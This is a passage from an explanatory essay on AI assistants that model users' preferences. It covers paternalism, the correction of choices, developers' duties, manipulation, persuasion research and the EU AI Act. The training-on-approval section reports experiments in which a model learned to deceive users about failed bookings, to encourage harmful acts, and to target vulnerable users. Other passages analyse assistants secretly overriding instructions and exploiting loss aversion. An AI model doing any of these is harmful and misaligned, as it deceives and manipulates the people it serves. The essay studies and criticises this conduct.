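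It is also unclear whether individuals' preferences changed at all. Of the 2,020 people who took part in March, only 246 answered again in December, so the study mostly compares different people on different days. When Goossens and Knoef separated changes within individuals from differences between them, none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For risk aversion, the within-person estimates were similar in size to the overall ones, but they were very imprecise because so few people took part twice. Simpler measures of risk and time preference showed no link with hospital admissions. Goossens and Knoef think those measures may be too coarse, but there may also have been little change to detect.

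Population averages can hide changes in individuals. In Goossens and Knoef's data, median risk aversion was almost identical in March and December. Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen (2026), in *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*, repeated an earlier Dutch experiment on risks to other people's health and money. The overall patterns largely held, but individuals' earlier and later answers were only modestly correlated. A developer can therefore use stable averages to set a sensible default for everyone, but an assistant acting for one person can't rely on them.

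If frightening news makes people more cautious for a day, an assistant shouldn't necessarily act on that caution, since they may regret it within a week. But the news may also have taught them something about the risks they face, which would make their caution reasonable.

### Learning from preferences that vary

Much of this evidence is compatible with learning from preferences. People gave the same answer to the uncontroversial kidney cases at least 99 per cent of the time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. *PluriHarms* also reports that adapting to individual raters predicted ratings more accurately than relying on the consensus, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise.

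Some variation in preferences is also reasonable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that people want different things from a language model depending on the task, their expertise and how much time they have. A programmer may want a two-line answer while fixing an urgent fault and a full explanation when learning a new language. If a system ignores the situation, her preferences will look unstable, but she may have a stable preference for short answers in emergencies. According to Gârbacea, the key challenge for systems that adapt to their users is telling such lasting patterns from passing noise.

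A system can't meet this challenge by finding what makes a person's answers change. A deadline and a change of wording may both affect what the programmer asks for, but only the deadline gives her a reason to want something different. Deciding which influences count as reasons requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't avoid.

Another reply is that a 75 per cent tendency is still information. The Bradley–Terry model represents it as a difference of about 1.1 between two scores, and a system that picks the favoured option will match the person's choice three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. They object that the same figure can come from people with no view or from a quirk of wording, as the four explanations for A's 75 per cent show. More elaborate noise models could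 in principle allow for these differences, but to fit them developers would need people's answers to repeated and reworded questions.

A system can also represent uncertainty about what a person wants instead of settling on one answer, as Cohn and colleagues' triage profiles do to some extent. An assistant could then ask her what she wants whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.

But asking Kate what she prefers settles the question only if she already has a preference. If she forms one while answering, the wording can affect what she decides. She might book a mediocre restaurant if her assistant asks whether she would mind being turned away from the fashionable one, but take her chances if it asks whether she would enjoy an evening there. She might sincerely endorse either answer, so the assistant's choice of wording would help determine her preference.

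## When modelling a person becomes paternalism

Kate's assistant could avoid the problem of wording by not asking her anything. But it would be acting paternalistically if it concluded from her record that caution was making her miss good evenings, then cancelled her usual table and directed her to the fashionable restaurant for her own good.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, under which one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with their capacity to set and pursue their own ends, without their consent, in the belief that this will benefit them. All three conditions must hold. A bank that blocks a risky payment only to avoid a lawsuit isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the customer's benefit. An assistant that hides a shopping app after midnight at its user's request isn't being paternalistic either, because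 the user consented. With an AI system, the belief about what benefits the user may belong to the developers.

An assistant can interfere with a person's means or with her ends. Suppose a traveller wants to reach her sister's wedding on time and tells her assistant to book the 9 o'clock train, not knowing that engineering work will delay it by three hours. If the assistant books the 8 o'clock train without asking, it corrects her means. If it decides that she needs a rest and books nothing, it overrides her end. Both choices depart from her instruction, but booking the earlier train serves a purpose she already had.

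Risk aversion blurs the distinction between means and ends. An assistant that buys shares for a cautious saver changes only her means if her caution serves another goal, but it overrides one of her ends if she dislikes risk for its own sake. The assistant can't determine how serious its interference is without information about why she is cautious.

### Which uses of an attribute are paternalistic

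Correcting an attribute of how a person decides directly raises the problem of paternalism, because the assistant departs from her way of deciding on the ground that this is better for her. The correction is not paternalistic if she agrees to it, as when she asks the assistant to point out her arithmetical errors.

Taking a person's attributes into account is usually harmless, since it only helps the assistant interpret what the person wants. It becomes paternalistic when the assistant acts on the preference it inferred instead of the one the person stated. Suppose the woman who underestimated her chance of winning $100 tells her assistant to take the certain $40, but it gambles because it has inferred that she cares only about average winnings. The inference may be correct, but the assistant has still disobeyed her when it could have told her the odds.

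An assistant that reproduces a person's attribute is seldom paternalistic, because it acts as she would. The exception is when she wants to depart from her habits. If Kate decides to risk a bad meal on her birthday and the assistant books the mediocre restaurant to spare her a disappointment, it is applying her usual caution after she told it not to.

### The argument for correction

The case for correcting people without asking them has four premises:

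1. Some choices are mistakes by the person's own standards.
2. A system can tell which choices these are.
3. Acting on the corrected preference serves the person better.
4. Doing so without asking is permissible.

Some choices are clearly mistakes of this kind. A man with a nut allergy who orders a curry without knowing that it contains cashews will not get what he wants, and he would agree as soon as someone told him about the nuts.

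The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this picture does not extend to every inconsistency. In their view, much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside an error-prone psychology, so correcting the errors should reveal the agent's true preferences. But psychology gives little reason to believe that such an agent exists. Someone may take cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. She need not have reasoned badly either time, so better reasoning might not reveal which she really prefers.

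This objection does not apply to the man with the allergy. A waiter can correct him using only a fact the man lacks and an aim he already has. But the objection does count against assuming that a person already has a deep preference on every question for an assistant to find.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare from conflicting choices without assuming an inner agent. By their standard, cake is better for a person than fruit only if she never picks fruit when both are available. If her choice depends on the layout of the counter, neither ranks above the other. An analyst may set aside a choice only with independent evidence that something was wrong with it, such as evidence that she misread a label. An analyst using this standard avoids inventing preferences, but it often gives an assistant no guidance when people's choices conflict.

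### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from their errors, so a system needs a standard of correctness, which usually comes from its developers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) question whether the "true" values that a correction aims to recover correspond to anything real, and whether corrections might discard valuable information. They cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications. A developer who treated this hesitation as noise would lose evidence that the decision was hard.

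They also worry that someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that criticises the developer's company. If the developer decides that half of those 60 are biased towards negative information and leaves them out, the critical answer loses 40 to 30.

Leaving raters' choices uncorrected can also bias a model. If raters tend to pick whichever answer appears first, a reward model trained on their raw choices may treat position as a sign of quality. Developers can prevent this by showing each answer first half the time, without deciding which raters were wrong. Corrections based on a view of what people ought to prefer are much riskier. For these, developers could at least keep raters' original choices and publish the correction rule, so that outsiders can see what changed.

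### Benefit and permission

Even an assistant that usually identifies mistakes correctly can leave people worse off. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time when it treats a user's instruction as a mistake. Overruling her gains her $100 when it is right and costs her $300 when it is wrong, so the average gain is

$$0.8 \times \$100 - 0.2 \times \$300 = \$20$$

If she would pay $25 to have the assistant follow her instructions, these corrections make her worse off on average.

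A person whose AI assistant corrects her decisions may lose opportunities to learn. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that large-scale steering by AI could inhibit the learning through which people adapt in their own ways to new circumstances. He cites evidence that experienced traders are less prone to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more highly because one owns it. An assistant that had always corrected for the effect might have prevented traders from outgrowing it. The case for correction is strongest when a mistake is obvious, serious and irreversible, such as a fatal overdose, which leaves the person no chance to learn.

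Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if autonomy matters for its own sake, there may always be a reason not to interfere with someone's plans without their consent. Other reasons can outweigh it, as in extreme cases where the need to interfere is obvious and there is no time to ask. Few investment decisions are like this, but an automatic pill dispenser that refuses to release a second dose to a confused patient at night may be such a case.

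Defenders of correction can reply that no choice is free of influence. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended interventions that guide people towards better choices without removing any options. For example, an employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. In a later book, Sunstein argued that such influences are inevitable. A pension form needs some default, just as an assistant has to mention one option first.

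Koralus points out that the employer could instead require everyone to choose. He also argues that influencing the outcome isn't inevitable, because for many decisions equivalent wordings produce roughly the same results. And an arrangement that nobody designed differs from one designed to steer people, much as an old city that grew gradually differs from a planned one. But he accepts that requiring people to decide everything would demand too much of their attention.

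Assistants will often need defaults, and it seems reasonable to choose ones that help most users. But this doesn't justify overruling a user who has given an instruction. People enrolled in a pension by default can opt out if they notice the form, but users can't object when an agent secretly replaces their instruction.

### Three cases

Omar has $40,000 in savings and orders his AI agent to put all of it into a new cryptocurrency. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of multiplying his money by 50 and will otherwise lose everything. The bet returns $20,000 on average, half his stake. If he thinks the chance is 5 per cent, he expects an average return of $100,000, and his order may rest on a factual mistake. But he may know the odds and care more about a small chance of great wealth than about keeping his savings. The bet would then be reckless but not a mistake by his own standards, so the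 argument for correction would not apply.

The agent can ask Omar what he thinks the odds are. If he is wrong, it can tell him so instead of changing his order. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a human financial adviser can't prevent a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him. Omar's agent could likewise refuse openly and leave him free to place the bet elsewhere. Quietly buying an index fund with his money would be much harder to defend, even if it made him richer.

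Ruth must choose between an operation and long-term medication. She accepts the operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but refuses it when told that 10 per cent die. The two figures describe the same risk, so at least one answer looks like an error, although she might reasonably take a doctor's choice of words as a hint about what he recommends. An assistant that detects the conflict still can't determine which answer to discard. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, neither treatment is better for her, and if Infante and colleagues are right, she may have no hidden preference between them.

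An assistant that picked a treatment for Ruth would therefore be making her decision, not correcting it. It could instead show her both descriptions together, tell her that her answer had changed, and ask what worries her about each treatment. She might say that she dreads dying in surgery more than dying slowly at home, which would be a reason to refuse the operation however anyone described the odds.

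Every month, Lena plans to save $300 on payday but then spends it. Suppose spending the money is worth 300 to her and saving it is worth 400, but she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. A week before payday, she values spending at 150 and saving at 200, so she plans to save. On payday, she values spending at the full 300 and saving still at 200, so she spends.

Hers is the strongest case for correction, because she set the standard she fails to meet. But her plan isn't necessarily her true preference. She may make it in a puritanical mood, then spend the money on dinners with friends and never regret it. An assistant would have better evidence that the spending was a mistake if she regretted it and renewed the plan after seeing a year's results.

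Lena also has time to consent. She could ask the assistant to delay any large purchase until two days after she orders it. Because spending would no longer bring an immediate reward, on payday she would again value it at 150 and saving at 200. The assistant would be correcting the effect of her impatience, but at her request. She would have to decide in advance whether she could cancel the delay, since she might cancel it on payday if she could do so instantly, but might be unable to make an urgent purchase if she couldn't cancel it at all.

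### What developers owe their users

Whether Omar's agent can refuse his order depends on how its developers designed it. Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that developers have a duty of care to their users, as manufacturers do. They quote the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which established that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those closely affected by their acts or omissions.

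With AI agents, it is harder to say what counts as an injury. If the harm is the loss of money, the duty of care supports limits on very risky bets. If a user cares about risk in itself, an agent harms her whenever it acts on a risk attitude she doesn't endorse, and the duty requires developers to match her attitude carefully. So developers could cite the duty of care to justify either refusing Omar's order or carrying it out.

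Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between reckless and negligent failures in this duty. A driver who knows her brakes are bad is reckless, while one who never had them checked is negligent. To avoid negligence, developers should test agents with different risk attitudes before release and give users the results. Users who then choose a bold agent share responsibility for its losses.

A user's informed choice may not be enough to justify offering an assistant. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to offer one that takes such large risks that it might put all a client's money into lottery tickets. They give no general rule, because the answer depends on the stakes and the field, and they acknowledge that limits for users' own good are controversial. They also describe compromises between a proxy and a tool, such as an agent that starts from a default and adapts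 only partly to its user.

Some limits can be justified without paternalism. A self-driving car that refuses to speed protects pedestrians, and a company that refuses wild trades may be protecting itself from lawsuits. Developers should state their reason for a limit, because it affects whom the limit should cover. A speed limit that protects pedestrians should apply to every passenger, but a ban on $40,000 bets meant to protect people like Omar makes much less sense for a millionaire.

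Buchak's cautious default may not protect developers from blame, because a client who misses out on gains also has grounds for complaint. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that anyone who assumes losses matter more than missed gains is already taking a strongly risk-averse view. Developers who choose cautious defaults to be safe are therefore acting on their own risk attitude, which their users may not share.

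### Answering to a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid much of the dispute over true preferences by giving the assistant a different goal. They argue that an AI system serving one person should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. It still has to learn what its user prefers to help her, but satisfying those preferences is not the goal in itself.

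They argue that current training already does this to some extent. In RLHF, raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. The raters' choices therefore teach a model to meet a standard, even though developers describe the method as learning preferences.

One reason given for abandoning preferences as the goal is that people's values change. When someone's wants change because she learns new facts, an assistant can aim at what she would want if she were fully informed. But a person who takes up a new way of life, or slowly loses interest in her career, isn't necessarily better informed than before. If she isn't, more information can't settle whether the assistant should serve her old wants or her new ones.

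According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant allows that it may be wrong about what a person wants. It recognises that some options are too different to rank, and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

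This ideal clearly implies that the assistant should help Ruth understand both treatments and leave the choice to her. It should support Lena's plan because it reflects something she values, but accept that she may come to value saving less. What it should do for Omar depends more on its role. A broker mainly carries out orders, perhaps after a warning, while an adviser is supposed to recommend suitable investments and might refuse.

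Appealing to a role doesn't always settle how an assistant should behave, though. Li notes that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept principles such as autonomy and acting for the patient's good, but an assistant modelled on a nurse could talk to Ruth quite differently from one modelled on a doctor. A role's norms can also be paternalistic. Doctors once commonly kept cancer diagnoses from patients, and an assistant trained on their standards would have done the same.

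Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let society decide collectively what makes a good assistant, and they allow a person's values to take priority over her immediate requests. So someone still has to judge what Omar values and whether his order conflicts with those values, which is much the same problem the argument for correction faced. Their view is more helpful about how an assistant should behave when it is unsure than about when it may overrule someone.

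### Asking, disclosing and undoing

Asking the user is the most direct safeguard, because a correction she agrees to is not paternalistic. But she needs enough time and information to decide. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent the crash. They warn that developers of AI agents may be tempted to avoid liability by making users approve plans at the last second, which would not count as real consent.

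Telling the user about a decision afterwards takes less of her time than asking for her consent first. The agent can explain what it did and why, so that she can object before it does the same again. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, it could tell her how likely that outcome had been and ask whether she still wants it to take such risks. But she hasn't consented to the original decision, so disclosure suits small, reversible corrections better than large ones.

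An agent should also disclose its guesses about the user. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions and acts on what it infers. The paper warns that AI systems often phrase their output so authoritatively that they hide subjective judgments. It suggests letting users edit the system's proposals or give the system their own ideas to refine. Lena could then change "you want to stop wasting money" to "I want to save for a holiday", which might lead to quite different advice.

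An assistant can also act first and let the user reverse what it did. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One asked for confirmation before recording a dose, another recorded it automatically but offered an undo button, and the third was fully automatic. Thirty-two people tried all three versions with placebos or empty containers and rated each from 1 to 5, though only 27 gave complete answers about control.

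| Version | People who ranked it first | Autonomy and control | Overall satisfaction | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm first | 12 | 3.86 | 4.06 | 3.06 |
| Automatic with undo | 17 | 4.01 | 4.31 | 3.31 |
| Fully automatic | 3 | 3.14 | 3.22 | 2.62 |

People preferred both versions that let them intervene to the fully automatic one, even though the automatic one interrupted them least. The difference between the confirm and undo versions was too small to be reliable. The study also does not isolate the value of the undo button, because the fully automatic version started recognising medicines by itself, while users started recognition in the other two. Some users may have disliked the automatic start more than the missing button.

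The study by You and Zhou tested control over a record of medication, not whether people would accept a system that overruled their decision to take a pill. There seems to be little direct evidence on that question. Most participants in Keswani and colleagues' survey wanted an AI to correct systematic errors, but they may react differently when an assistant overrules a particular decision they still think is right.

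People also differ in how much they want to decide for themselves. You and Zhou interviewed 11 older adults, several of whom preferred the fully automatic version. Some had poor memory, weak eyesight or trembling hands, and for them each request for confirmation was another task. Developers who made them confirm every dose to protect their autonomy would override their considered choice about how much help to accept.

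## When modelling a person becomes manipulation

A user can usually tell when an assistant has overruled her, because a booking has disappeared or an order has changed. An assistant can produce the same result less visibly by choosing words that lead her to make the decision herself. Manipulation means influencing people covertly or by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, instead of giving them reasons. A measurement of how someone decides is useful for manipulating them because it can show where their reasoning is weak.

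### One insurance offer, told four ways

Maya owns a bicycle worth $1,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will be stolen this year. An AI assistant can offer her insurance for $80. The policy pays out $50 on average, so it costs her $30 more than it returns. Her past choices suggest that she is loss-averse and gives losses twice as much weight as ordinary spending.

| Kind of influence | How the assistant handles the offer |
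|---|---|
| Persuasion | It gives the price and the odds, and argues that she should buy because she couldn't afford a new bicycle |
| Honest personalisation | It gives the price, the odds and the average payout, and explains that it is mentioning the policy because she seems to mind losses |
| Paternalism | It hides the offer for her own good, because the policy is poor value |
| Manipulation | It describes an empty bicycle rack, gives the price as 22 cents a day and leaves out the odds |

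The manipulative version changes which amounts feel like losses. If Maya thinks of the premium as ordinary spending and of theft as a loss, she compares $80 with 0.05 × 2 × $1,000 = $100, and buys. If she thinks of both as losses, she compares 2 × $80 = $160 with $100, and declines. The assistant can therefore decide whether she buys by choosing how to describe the premium. A customer who gave losses no extra weight would compare $80 with $50 and decline either way.

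An act can be both paternalistic and manipulative, because paternalism depends on the aim and the lack of consent, while manipulation depends on the means. An assistant that called the premium a certain loss of $80 just to put Maya off a bad purchase would be doing both. Manipulation doesn't have to leave her worse off, since she may be glad to have a policy she was manipulated into buying. A selfish motive also doesn't turn persuasion into manipulation, since a broker who earns a commission can still give her true and relevant reasons to buy.

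One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person heard an honest explanation of it. Maya would probably not mind hearing that the assistant mentioned the policy because she dislikes losses, but she might well cancel if she heard that it had left out the odds because people like her buy when they picture an empty rack.

### Using the model as a lever

A company can deliberately use a model of its customers against them. By the same arithmetic, a customer who multiplies losses by λ would pay up to $50 × λ for the policy, which is $100 for Maya and $150 for someone who gives losses triple weight. A seller who knew each customer's λ could charge each one nearly the maximum. The seller could profit just as much from low confidence. An assistant might persuade a customer who doubts her own judgment to buy the policy just by repeatedly asking whether she is sure she wants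 to go without cover.

A seller doesn't always need the model, though. At $80, a seller who shows the picture of the empty rack can sell the policy to everyone whose λ is above 1.6 without knowing who they are. Knowing each customer's λ helps only if the seller can vary the price or send each customer a message that would work less well on others. Whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive therefore depends on how much people differ in what persuades them.

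### When changing the user pays

Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it, if developers train a system to satisfy users and the system can affect what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In the usual model, a fixed function $R$ determines the reward for each action the system takes. The paper replaces $R$ with $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the user's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change $\theta$ as well as the outside situation, so the system can alter the standard by which the user will judge its later actions.

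Suppose an investment app sends Paul a tip in each of two months. He is cautious at first, and would rate a tip about index funds 6 out of 10, a tip that mixes funds with single shares 4, and a speculative tip 0. Fund tips leave his tastes as they are. After one mixed tip, however, he would rate mixed tips 9, and after one speculative tip he would rate speculative tips 10. His tastes don't change again in the second month. The app sends the same kind of tip both times, and its developers could add up his ratings in three ways:

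$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is his state at the start, $\theta_t$ his state when he receives each tip, and $\theta_H$ his state at the end.

| Tips | By his initial preferences | By his preferences at the time | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
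| Index funds | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Mixed | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = **13** | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Speculative | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each way of adding up the ratings favours a different kind of tip. Using Paul's final preferences favours speculation, because his earlier objection to it no longer counts. Using his preferences at the time counts that objection once, which is enough to rule out speculation but not the milder change. Only using his initial preferences favours leaving him as he was.

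Carroll and colleagues match each of these objectives to a rough counterpart in current practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count users' reactions as they happen, which resembles the real-time objective. RLHF can resemble the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on them over long conversations comes close to the initial objective.

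The initial objective looks safest in Paul's case, but it can also go badly wrong. If he had been reckless when he installed the app, an app with this objective would have kept him reckless, even if he had begun to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

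We also can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is manipulative. Suppose the app taught the piano, and Paul at first gave simple tunes a 6 and Bach a 0, but gave Bach a 10 after a month of practice. The table would be the same, yet most people would call this education. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about an example in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem desirable if the same mathematics is used to describe a different story. Whether it is manipulative depends on how the system changes the person, which a sum of ratings leaves out.

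Planning further ahead can increase a system's incentive to influence people. If the app maximised Paul's ratings as he gave them, it would send fund tips when planning over one month, mixed tips over two to four months, and speculative tips over six or more, because a longer period leaves more time for later ratings to make up for his first bad one. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases where one action changes a person's preferences permanently. Short horizons cause a different problem, because a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take account of the trust it would lose.

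### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn this kind of influence. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to produce answers that earned a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed.

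The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy conversations harder to exploit. Even when only 2 per cent gave approval for harmful encouragement, the model learned to pick them out from their background and what they had written. It gave them the harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. In most of these runs, the background information implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them without that hint. It learned to tell users apart because doing so earned more approval, without anyone having built profiles of them for this purpose.

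Standard safeguards worked only in part. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, it led the model to stop lying about the tickets and instead talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

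When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning sounds paternalistic, but it may not reflect how the model chose its answers. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't accept a model's stated concern for the user as proof that its advice is good.

These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. The users were simulated, and in one task the researchers made harmful actions turn out pleasantly for these users, which they call unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards, though the effect also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model. Later evidence from a real product supports part of the finding. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and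 the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update flattered users in general, so it doesn't confirm that a deployed system would single out vulnerable ones.

### Does a profile make an AI more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates, each against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, people who debated it had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information,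 its advantage was 22 per cent and could have been due to chance. The information did not measurably help human opponents.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with and without the facts to test whether the facts themselves helped. They originally reported a significant difference, but it came from a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the odds were 49 per cent higher with the facts, with a margin of error from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether personalisation had any effect.

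A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had very little effect. In it, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. In some conditions the model received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others the researchers used this information, together with nine demographic and political facts, to train the model or to select its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. By comparison, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people 8.34 points, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence added another 2.29.

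Current models can persuade people very well without a profile of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. On political issues, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had researched the topics in advance, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also raised about 15 pence more for charity than canvassers did for every £1 that people could give.

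The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. This is a danger to anyone who talks to such a system, whatever their attributes.

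In the same experiments, the AI's lead over humans varied little across different kinds of participants. The researchers examined 14 characteristics, some of them psychological, and only people's existing views on the issue and their knowledge of it clearly affected the size of the lead. If most people are persuaded by the same large set of facts, profiling them would add little. But this is only indirect evidence, because the researchers compared AI and human persuaders, not messages adapted to different people.

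None of these three studies gave the AI a measure of risk attitude, loss aversion or confidence. The closest evidence comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which reports that ChatGPT's messages were effective when it adapted them to traits such as personality or regulatory focus. Regulatory focus is on Mainali and Weber's list of cognitive attributes. But the outcomes were attitudes and intended behaviour, so the result doesn't show that people would act differently. Maya's attribute may also matter more for insurance than her age or party would in a political debate, because it directly affects how she judges the offer.

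A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data made an AI 20 points more persuasive to 2 per cent of people and no more persuasive to anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, close to what the 2025 study found. No one has shown that the gain is concentrated this way, but Williams and colleagues' results are a reason to check.

These experiments also mostly measure the effect of one conversation. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on participants' political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. A personal assistant could renew its influence every day and learn from each attempt what works on its user. The evidence so far therefore suggests that knowing a few demographic facts doesn't make an AI much more persuasive, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a detailed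 model of how one person decides.

### Teaching people how to answer

Developers can also influence people in order to learn from them more accurately. Every algorithm that learns from human comparisons assumes some rule for how people make those comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the assumed rule instead of changing it.

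Participants compared short routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts four moves from the destination. One route makes three moves and collects three coins, but ends seven moves away. The other makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing. The first route has scored 0 and the second −3, so a person who counts only the points scored so far should prefer the first. But if the vehicle then drives straight to its destination, it finishes with 43 points after the first route and 46 after the second, so a person who judges the quality of the decisions should prefer the second.

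The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other in three ways. Displaying the relevant score beside each route worked for both rules, and so did teaching people to calculate it. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" reliably moved answers towards points scored so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no reliable difference in the same game. In a version with random events, a question designed to encourage one rule pushed people significantly towards another. The groups that received training or a new question had only nine or ten people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

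Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers had told everyone what each coin and move was worth. The claim is harder to defend when people judge a chatbot's answers, because a rater may form her preference while answering. A new question may then give her a different preference, whereas a rater with a settled preference may only express it differently. Developers could check by asking the rater the ordinary question again a week later, in a different setting. If her answer had moved in the direction of the training, the training would have changed more than how she expressed her preference.

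Openly teaching raters a rule isn't manipulation, since they know what they are learning and can object. Asking them a leading question without telling them it is leading comes closer to manipulation. Either method can also remove information a system needs to model a person. If developers trained Kate to compare restaurants by their average outcome, for example, her answers would fit a standard algorithm better, but the data would no longer show her caution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study risk aversion, though they suggest their methods might extend to it.

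### The law and what users object to

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause such harm.

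The Act does not name risk attitude or low confidence as vulnerabilities. A healthy, well-paid adult who is unusually afraid of losses is therefore not vulnerable in the Act's sense. She might be if her low confidence resulted from dementia, or if heavy debts had made her desperate to avoid another loss. Otherwise she would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques. Maya's insurance would probably not qualify under that ban, because overpaying by $30 a year is not significant harm, although the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, do count harms that build up over time. A nervous saver would have a much stronger case if an assistant had frightened her into moving her whole pension.

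The Act is less clear about systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour even if this is not their objective, and the recitals say that the harm need not be intended. But because the Act uses the word "purposefully", a developer could argue that a technique was not purposeful if the system learned it from users' approval.

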